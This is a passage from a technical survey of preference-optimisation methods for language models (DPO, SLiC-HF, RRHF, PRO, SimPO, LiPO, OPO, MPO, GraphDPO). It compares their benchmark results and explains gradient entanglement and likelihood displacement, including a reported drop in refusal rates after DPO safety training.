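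DPO doesn't divide by length either, but its reference model offsets part of the problem. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-likelihood after training. For SimPO, it was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. For DPO, it was 0.59. The reference model cancels a long response's initial disadvantage, but a long response still has more tokens whose probabilities can change.

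The same experiments cast doubt on the idea behind SLiC, that a model should give better text a higher likelihood. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower per-token likelihood. DPO still produced better chat models than RRHF and SLiC-HF, which directly train the model to give preferred responses a higher likelihood. PPO had shown the same pattern in the RRHF experiments.

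SLiC-HF did better on mathematics. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the preference training.

| Setting | SFT | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1% | 4.8% | 33.7% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5% | 37.8% | 39.7% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.3% | 44.3% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
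| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Llama 3 Instruct lost nearly 19 points with DPO and only about two with SLiC-HF. Meng and colleagues attribute a similar result for ORPO, another of the methods, to its SFT term. SLiC-HF also has an SFT term, but so does RRHF, whose score fell sharply on Mistral Base. A mismatch in prompt format may also have affected some of these results. Still, a chat benchmark alone would not have shown that DPO's lead over SLiC-HF came with a loss of ability elsewhere.

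### Comparisons with more equal tuning

SimPO's lead over DPO did not hold up well in later work. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, under one training procedure. Every model went through SFT, then trained on the same fixed preference pairs. They trained 3B and 8B Llama 3 models on Reddit summaries and chat, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. They repeated the chat experiments on Mistral 7B and tested mathematical reasoning on 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models.

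After this tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse. Whether a loss compares the two responses mattered most. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because they depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses, which raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's independently, did worse. Whether the score used a reference model or ORPO's odds ratio made much less difference. The advantage of pairwise losses appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

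SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO were not among the eight. The hinge losses in SLiC-HF and RRHF are pairwise in this sense, so the result is mildly encouraging for them, but it doesn't outweigh their poor results in the SimPO experiments. A finding about training stages is also relevant to their design. ORPO and a related pointwise method, ASFT, originally combined the SFT loss and the preference loss in a single stage, as PRO can. Both worked better with a separate SFT stage followed by the preference loss alone. The SFT stage could be small, since most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5% to 10% of the SFT data.

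Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded methods that sample new responses during training, so their study can't show how much fresh data would add. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses between rounds of training and a separate preference model labels them. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO to the preference model. Zhang proposes training a preference model first, then training the language model on its estimated probabilities instead of only on which response won.

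That would also help to explain the RSO results. Moving from human pairs to labelled samples changed both the responses, which now came from the model, and the labels, which now came from a judge. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a separate judge can extract more from the same human data. Unlike the original DPO, SLiC-HF-sample-rank already had this advantage in 2023.

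Overall, the comparisons favour DPO over SLiC-HF on equal data, mostly because of its reference model rather than its logistic loss. When the hinge loss also uses a reference model, the difference in most tests is small enough that differences in tuning could hide it. On dialogue, the choice of data affected the results more than any of these changes to the loss.

### What developers adopted

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that SLiC-HF came out before DPO but did not catch on because of "a combination of luck and effectiveness". The experiments support the point about effectiveness for the version Google published, but they also suggest that the small change of adding the reference model would have removed most of the difference from DPO.

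DPO did not succeed immediately either. According to Lambert, developers took some months to find suitable data and the surprisingly low learning rates that DPO needs. Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023, started the trend of training with DPO, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B followed with DPO or one of its variants.

DPO's reference model adds some training time and memory use, but not enough to deter developers. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which has no reference model, ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Developers can also compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities before training, so that DPO, like SLiC-HF, needs only one model in memory during training.

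DPO remains in use in 2026, now alongside reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) names DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the preference methods for its Arabic-centred models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model. Like RRHF, GRPO learns from several responses to one prompt, but it generates them during training and uses the size of their rewards as well as their order.

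Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has a small lead over DPO and its variants. He expects the lead to last because work on reasoning models is improving the software for reinforcement learning. He still considers DPO a reasonable choice, since it lets developers test changes to their data quickly, and he thinks the data and the starting model matter far more than the algorithm.

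## What lowering bad responses does, 2023 to 2026

SLiC-HF, RRHF, PRO and DPO all lower the likelihood of worse responses, whereas SFT on a model's best samples only raises the likelihood of good ones. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this helps. In the SLiC-HF experiments, adding a hinge loss to SFT on the best samples raised the win rate by about 20 points. In the arithmetic experiments by Hiss and colleagues, adding a ranking loss raised accuracy by about one point.

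### When it helps

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared losses with and without a "negative gradient", their name for a term that lowers the probability of some responses. They began with an artificial task in which every response was ten tokens long and they knew its exact reward. The starting model rarely produced the best responses in one version of the task, while in the other the best responses were close to its usual output.

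IPO, which lowers the probability of worse responses, did better than running SFT on the best samples in both versions. Its lead over the strongest method without a negative gradient was smaller when the best responses were already common. Adding a single term that lowered the probability of the worse responses to SFT on the best samples closed most of the gap to IPO. IPO's advantage therefore came mainly from lowering those responses, not from another feature of its loss.

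The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained language models to control the length of their responses. When the shortest responses earned the most reward, the model had to change its usual behavior a lot, and DPO did much better than training on the preferred responses with SFT. When responses of average length earned the most, the two methods did about equally well. DPO also raised the reward more than SFT did on two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

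The SLiC-HF result on Reddit summaries fits this pattern, because the judge favoured summaries about 60% longer than those the SFT model wrote. The arithmetic result fits less well, because the model rarely solved those problems, so lowering the probability of its wrong solutions should have helped more than it did.

Lowering the probability of one response also shifts probability to others, mostly to whichever was already most likely. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a training step lowers only the log-probability of the third. With a step size of 1 on the scores that feed the softmax, the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%. The second token loses probability even though the loss has no term for it. This shift speeds up learning if the most likely response is good, but it can entrench a mediocre one.

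Tajwar and colleagues prove that making bad responses less likely can also help make preferred ones more likely. Their proof assumes that, on average, a change to the model that makes the preferred response more likely does not do the same for the dispreferred one. This assumption often fails when both responses answer the same prompt.

### Why both likelihoods can fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how training can lower both likelihoods while the ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between them, still improves. (They are a different team from the one behind RRHF.) Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, which are the directions in which a change in the model's parameters raises each of them fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the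 log-likelihoods change by approximately

$$\text{preferred:}\;\; C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \text{dispreferred:}\;\; C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change in parameters raises both responses. Because it appears in both formulas, neither response can move independently of the other, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

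The gap between the two log-likelihoods changes by $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response's log-likelihood rises only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the dispreferred response's falls only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. When the dot product lies between the two squared norms, both log-likelihoods move in the same direction. The researchers often found that the dispreferred response had the larger gradient, in which case both tend to fall.

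When SLiC-HF uses the preferred response as the SFT target, the SFT term multiplies the $g_w$ term in the update by $1+\lambda$ while the hinge loss is above zero. The next table uses invented values, $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, and leaves out the learning rate.

| SFT weight $\lambda$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
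| 0 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Without the SFT term, both the good and the bad response become less likely. In this example, only SFT weights between 0.25 and 0.8 make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely. Larger weights make both more likely.

In RRHF's formula as printed, the summed SFT term greatly outweighs the ranking loss. Training therefore almost always raises the probability of the best response, but it will probably also raise the probability of a bad response that resembles it.

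Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAI's summary comparisons with ten losses, including those of SLiC-HF and RRHF, and measured the log-likelihoods of held-out summaries. DPO lowered the log-likelihoods of both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries. SLiC-HF and RRHF raised those of the preferred summaries, as the theory predicts for losses with an SFT term. Under all ten losses, the preferred and dispreferred log-likelihoods tended to rise and fall together from step to step.

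Shared words are one source of this entanglement. For example, the correct response might be "Positive sentiment" and the incorrect one "Negative sentiment". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the upward push on the score of "sentiment" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, both pushes act on the same parameters, and the score of "sentiment" falls even after "Positive".

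Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO with two responses that differ in one token, assuming that the model is more confident about the later, shared tokens in the preferred response. DPO then makes the differing token in the preferred response more probable, leaves the probabilities of the tokens before it unchanged, and makes the tokens after it less probable. If the shared ending is long, the decrease across it can outweigh the increase for the differing token.

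They tested this by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, the correct one became more probable. Adding "sentiment" to both responses made the correct one less probable, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its probability further. The two gradients aligned more closely as the shared ending got longer. But the measured gradients did not cross the threshold at which the formulas predict a fall. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

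### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred response becomes less probable, other responses must become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but the probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

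They showed this in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred word before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred word | Dispreferred word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
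|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

To pick the next token, a model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors. The subtraction cancels what the two tokens have in common, which for "No" and "Never" includes most of their meaning.

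In a made-up example, "No" has the vector (1, 1), "Never" has (2, 0) and "Yes" has (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). A DPO step of size 1 in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. This widens the gap between them as intended, but the step also raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

This seems to contradict the sentiment experiment, where single-word responses behaved well, and a theorem by Yuan and colleagues that predicts that result. But the theorem assumes that the hidden vectors stay fixed and that the starting model spreads its probability evenly over several tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vectors change. Their models had also just learned to give the target word a high probability, so that probability could fall much further than it could rise.

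For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts which training pairs will cause displacement. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model uses to predict each token of $y$. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition under which the preferred response becomes less likely, but it uses hidden vectors instead of gradients. The score takes less compute because it needs only a pass through the model.

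To test the score, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on pairs with low scores raised the probability of the preferred responses, while pairs with higher scores lowered it, and the drop grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a simpler measure that earlier work had suggested, did not predict displacement.

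The most serious case occurred in safety training. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from chat models that already refused most such requests, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. DPO lowered the probability of the other refusal, which made refusals in general less likely. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

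Sampling pairs from the model itself helped in the SLiC-HF and RSO experiments, and Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresh samples and a negative gradient worked well together. The refusal result shows a limit to this approach. If nearly all of a model's samples are alike, training on a ranking of them can make the model less likely to produce what they share.

The theory applies to any convex loss on the difference between two log-likelihoods, including SLiC's hinge loss. But the main experiments used DPO, so they do not show that SLiC-HF would cause the same drop in refusals. Its SFT term might well prevent it, since the refusal rate no longer fell when Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did, so choosing pairs with distinct responses worked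 better than changing the loss.

### The warning from school mathematics

RRHF and PRO had already lowered accuracy on reasoning tests in 2023. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* trained four LLaMA models on ranked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 24.8% after SFT, 21.0% after PRO and 10.0% after RRHF, even though the objective still included an SFT term.

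The paper argues that these losses lower the probability of some responses too far. A wrong solution from a fine-tuned model may contain mostly sound steps and ordinary mathematical language, so making it much less probable can damage the model's ability to write any solution. The paper tests this by detaching the worse response, which means its score still counts towards the loss but the training step ignores its gradient. The loss can then correct the order only by raising the better response.

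The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gave a correct solution a higher per-token log-likelihood than an incorrect one, measured on new solutions to the training questions.

| Training | Accuracy, original loss | Accuracy, worse response detached | Ranking accuracy, original loss | Ranking accuracy, worse response detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.8% | – | 68.7% | – |
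| RRHF | 7.5% | 25.5% | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| PRO | 18.7% | 25.8% | 86.6% | 80.3% |

Models trained with the original losses ranked solutions better than those trained with the detached versions, but were worse at producing solutions.

Detaching repaired the damage, but it also removed most of what distinguishes a ranking loss from SFT. In the same experiment, plain SFT with additional correct solutions from the model reached 25.1%. The detached versions scored less than one point higher, which is within the variation between runs. On this task, nearly all the benefit came from raising the probability of good solutions.

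An unlimited downward push cannot be the whole explanation. RRHF did much more harm than PRO, even though its ranking loss stops pushing once the order is right and PRO's never stops. The paper suggests that PRO's temperature protected it by reducing the penalty on nearly good solutions. SLiC-HF was not part of this experiment, but models trained with it largely kept their mathematical ability in the later SimPO comparison.

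### Ways to limit the damage

All three ranking methods already include an SFT term, and removing it from PRO cut the overlap with reference text by more than half when there were two responses. But the term directly protects only its target response. The mathematics results show that it may not be enough, and the entanglement formulas show that giving it a large weight can also raise the probability of bad responses.

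A more targeted approach is to act only when a likelihood falls too low. DPO-Positive, which Yuan and colleagues include in their comparison, is the same as DPO until the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, when an extra penalty begins to push it back up. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* sets a floor under the bad responses instead. For a correct solution with score $s_p$ and an incorrect one with score $s_n$, it adds two terms inside a logarithm:

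$$e^{\,s_n - s_p} + e^{\,T - s_n}, \qquad T = 2s_{\min} - 2b - s_p$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score of any correct solution, and $b$ is an adjustable distance. The first term lowers the incorrect solution's score, $s_n$, and the second raises it. They balance when $s_n = s_{\min} - b$. With one correct solution at −1.0 and $b = 0.2$, the loss lowers an incorrect solution's score until it reaches −1.2 and raises it if it falls further.

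This loss averaged 29.9% accuracy across the four models, compared with 29.0% for SFT with extra correct solutions. Without the floor, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 7.0%. The distance $b$, which sets the floor, needs tuning. If the floor is too high, the scores stay close together, and if it is too low, it allows the same damage as having no floor.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two changes aimed at the gradients. One divides each response's gradient by that gradient's vector length, so that neither outweighs the other. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, the preferred response's probability would then rise and the dispreferred one's would fall. The other change compares only the tokens that distinguish the responses, such as "Positive" and "Negative".

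*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), the unrelated method that is also called PRO, traces the problem to a missing part of DPO's loss. Let $d = \beta[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]$ be the gap between the two implicit rewards. The DPO loss for one pair splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\log\sigma(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

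The first part rewards a wider gap in favour of the preferred response. The second is a regulariser that penalises a gap in either direction. Because the regulariser doesn't depend on which response people preferred, it could in principle cover every possible pair of responses, but ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pair.

Suppose the preferred response's log-likelihood has fallen by 10 and the other's by 20. DPO's loss would be the same if the first had risen by 5 and the second had fallen by 5, because the gap between them widens by 10 in both cases. With $\beta = 0.1$, a regulariser that also compared each response with all the unlabelled ones, whose likelihoods have barely changed, would add a penalty about nine times as large in the first case as in the second.

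Comparing every possible response is impossible, so the 2025 method treats all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response". DPO already computes the probabilities of the labelled responses, and the hyper response's probability is one minus their sum. At the optimum, the hyper response's probability is multiplied by some factor $C$, the probabilities of responses that people favoured by more than $C$, and those of responses they disfavoured by less. The absolute likelihoods of the labelled responses can therefore no longer drift up or down together.

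This guarantee applies to the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It also does not cover changes within the hyper response. The paper argues that these changes matter little because almost all unlabelled responses start with a tiny probability. This argument is weaker for refusals, where the harmful answers may be unlabelled responses that already have a fairly high probability.

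Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, limit the push on each response separately. They treat the reference model's output as a mixture in which a fraction $\alpha$ of responses are of the preferred kind. A response can then be at most $1/\alpha$ times as common among preferred responses as in the reference model's output, which gives training a stopping point. An earlier method used the ratio of a response's frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among non-preferred ones. That ratio has no upper limit, so the method's gradients could suddenly become very large.

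The pushes on the log-likelihood of a response $y$ are

$$\text{preferred:}\;\; 1 - (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(\Delta_\theta(y)) \;\text{ upwards}, \qquad \text{non-preferred:}\;\; (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\Delta_\theta(y)) \;\text{ downwards}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the other both start at 0.25. If both responses' log-likelihoods then fall by 3, the upward push grows to 0.93 and the downward push shrinks to 0.02. DPO would keep pushing the responses apart with equal strength, because the gap between their log-likelihoods has not changed.

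The loss also works without pairs, since it needs only a set of preferred responses and a set of non-preferred ones. That makes it pointwise, and pointwise losses did worse than pairwise ones in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The method assumes that $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt. Refusals are again a difficult case, because a model may refuse some unsafe prompts almost every time and others hardly at all.

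## Learning from more than two responses, 2024 to 2026

PRO is based on the idea that a model learns more from a whole ranking than from separate pairs. Song and colleagues' experiments with longer rankings couldn't show whether this is true, because adding responses usually also raised the quality of the best one. A longer ranking might help because the model trains on more responses per prompt, because some of those responses are better, or because the loss makes better use of their order. Later studies vary in how well they separate these explanations.

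### LiPO and its verdict on PRO

The cleanest test of the loss alone comes from Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO* (Listwise Preference Optimization). The Google researchers borrowed from learning to rank, a field that trains search engines to order documents for a query. The prompt stands in for the query and the responses for the documents. Each response has a quality label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1, and its score is DPO's implicit reward, $s_i = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_i)$. Existing preference methods then match known ranking losses:

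| Ranking loss | Formula for one list | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} \log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | DPO |
| Pairwise hinge | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} \max(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j))$ | SLiC with a reference model; RRHF is similar |
| List MLE | $-\sum_k \log\big(e^{s_k}/\sum_{j\ge k} e^{s_j}\big)$ | PRO |

"PRO" here means only the repeated softmax over the ranking, applied to DPO's scores, without the published method's SFT term and temperature.

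Liu and colleagues object that pairwise losses ignore where the two responses stand in the list. They also object that list MLE uses only the order, so it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and it forces an order on ties. The second objection does not fully apply to PRO as published, because PRO's temperature depends on reward gaps.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, takes DPO's loss over all pairs and gives each pair a weight:

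$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} w_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the response's current position when the model's scores sort the list. The weight is the amount by which swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results that gives more credit for good items near the top:

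$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}$$

Suppose the model ranks three responses in reverse order, with the worst first. If their labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and logarithms are to base 2, the best-worst pair has a weight of 0.49, the middle-worst pair 0.15, and the best-middle pair 0.07. If the labels are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, no weight exceeds 0.01, so near-ties hardly affect training.

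In the experiments, a T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. Every loss used the same training lists, and the pairwise losses used all the pairs, so the number and quality of the responses can't explain differences in their results. The table gives win rates against the target text, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

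| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC with reference) | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| List MLE (PRO) | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way. List MLE did no better than DPO's loss over all pairs, but the results don't clearly show it to be worse either, so Liu and colleagues overstate a little when they call list objectives of this kind ineffective. LiPO-λ led DPO by three points on dialogue but by only about one on Reddit, which is within the margin of error. With an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, it led by about one point on both tasks.

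Human raters saw a larger difference on Reddit. They chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, DPO's in 19% and PRO's in 16%. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ's response in 27% of cases and DPO's and PRO's in 20% each.

A single softmax over the list, with the target divided in proportion to the labels, did much worse (58.6% on Reddit and 28.9% on dialogue). Liu and colleagues explain that this loss suits lists with few relevant items, such as search results where users click on only a few. Eight samples from one fine-tuned model are mostly plausible, so the loss spreads the target over all of them.

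Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the lists on the Reddit task. Most losses performed better with more than two responses per list, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as lists grew. PRO's premise is therefore partly right. More responses help, but fitting their exact order with list MLE works no better than comparing all the pairs.

The last test used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the target, DPO 25.5% and PRO 23.5%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ led DPO by just two or three prompts.

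### Using more of the same list

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (OPO), also used a loss function from search, but their results are more useful for measuring the value of extra responses. They built lists of eight responses by combining existing ones from UltraFeedback with new ones from a Llama 3 8B model. A reward model scored the responses, and each list kept the two best, the two worst and four others.

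OPO trains directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by its highest possible value. NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. OPO therefore replaces each response's position with probabilities. With two responses and the paper's usual temperature of 1, a score lead of 1 puts the leader first with a probability of 73%. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \frac{\sum_k \hat P_{jk}\,(2^{\psi_k}-1)}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

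where $\hat P_{jk}$ is the probability that response $k$ takes position $j$, and $N$ is the highest possible DCG. Making the approximation closer to true NDCG lowered performance, probably because it brought back the flat stretches where the model gets no gradient.

The next table gives win rates for Mistral-7B against its SFT version. The average covers AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark MT-Bench and two reward models, one of which had also scored the training data.

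| Loss | Responses used | AlpacaEval | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 8 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 8 | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| List MLE | 8 | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| LiPO-λ | 8 | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| OPO | 8 | 87.5% | 80.9% |

Using all eight responses instead of two raised DPO's average by about 11 points. Changing the loss while keeping the same eight responses added at most 2.6 more, and OPO's lead over LiPO-λ was negligible. Training on eight responses also meant processing four times as much text per prompt, which may account for some of the roughly 11-point gain.

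Comparing the best response with each of the others worked as well as comparing all pairs. The model apparently benefited from a wider range of worse responses but learned little from the order of those in the middle. PRO's ablations had suggested the same.

The gain depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2-0.5B, using all pairs instead of one raised the average of the same four tests by only 1.6 points, and OPO added another 1.5.

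### Sets of good and bad responses

If the order in the middle matters little, a loss can drop it. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO), split the responses into those above the prompt's mean reward and those at or below it, and trained on the share of the good set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{good}} e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y \in \text{all}} e^{s(y)}}$$

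When each set has one response, this is DPO. A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a bonus to each response's score. The bonus grows with the distance between the response's reward and the mean reward, so clear successes and failures count more than borderline cases.

Gupta and colleagues trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

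| Benchmark | Model | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.4% | 20.3% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 18.5% | 18.4% | 18.5% |

The gain on AlpacaEval 2 did not carry over to Arena-Hard. DPO usually uses only the best and worst of the four responses, so MPO's lead combines the effects of a new loss and extra data.

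MPO's much larger lead on Llama 3 8B Instruct (49.0% against 40.3% for DPO) is weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figure from the SimPO paper, but generated their own responses for MPO and scored them with a different reward model. The gap may therefore be due to better labels as much as to the loss.

MPO pushes each good response up in proportion to $e^{s(y)}$, so the good response that has already gained the most gets the strongest push. The loss can therefore fall a long way while the other good responses gain little.

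### Ties and preference graphs

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, give each good response a contrast of its own. Their method, GraphDPO, comes from a team at Amazon with no connection to LiPO. It draws an arrow from every response to each one that is strictly worse, and none between ties. The loss for response $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}}$$

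averaged over the responses that have something below them.

Suppose two correct responses score 2 and 0, and two incorrect ones both score 0. MPO pushes the first correct response up about seven times as hard as the second. GraphDPO pushes the second up about three times as hard as the first, because the second does not yet score higher than the incorrect ones.

The treatment of ties matters most when a response can only be right or wrong. If a model solves a problem in three of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain one right and one wrong response, and the other 13 are ties. A loss that needs a strict ranking has to order the responses in those 13 pairs arbitrarily.

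The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and programming problems (APPS). Each model sampled eight responses per prompt during training. "PRO" again means list MLE on DPO's scores. The GraphDPO row gives results without an optional extra that uses known solutions.

| Method | Responses used | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
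|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 8 | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 8 | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| MPO | 8 | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| GraphDPO | 8 | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

PRO clearly beat DPO only on GSM8K, while GraphDPO beat PRO by four to five points on the other two benchmarks. GraphDPO's advantage on the mathematics problems can't come from a graph with many levels, because the answers are only right or wrong. Liu and colleagues make the same point and attribute the advantage to the separate contrasts and the handling of ties.

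Another experiment suggests how much ties matter. With only two responses per prompt, PRO reached 86.7% on GSM8K and GraphDPO reached 88.8%. The two formulas are identical for two responses, so the difference probably comes from ties, meaning pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. The untrained model solved 81% of the problems, which implies that about 70% or more of the pairs were ties at the start. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

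The study also tested the effect of better responses directly, by adding a known correct solution to each graph. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.0 points with two samples per prompt but by only 0.3 with eight. Adding the same solutions did not improve PRO.

These comparisons give each loss the same number of samples, but the samples differ because each model trains on its own output. A loss that improves the model early on therefore also gives it better responses to learn from later. On MATH-500, the model scored only 32.8% before training, and training capped each response at 2,000 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish within a token limit.

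Liu and colleagues report that on APPS, where a program can pass only some of its tests, GraphDPO improved the model most on problems with many distinct levels of success. The gain over the untrained model was 16.8 points on problems with at most two levels and 36.2 on those with four or more. But the second group had 13 problems, and the first included problems on which all eight attempts scored the same, so there may have been less left to learn in that group.

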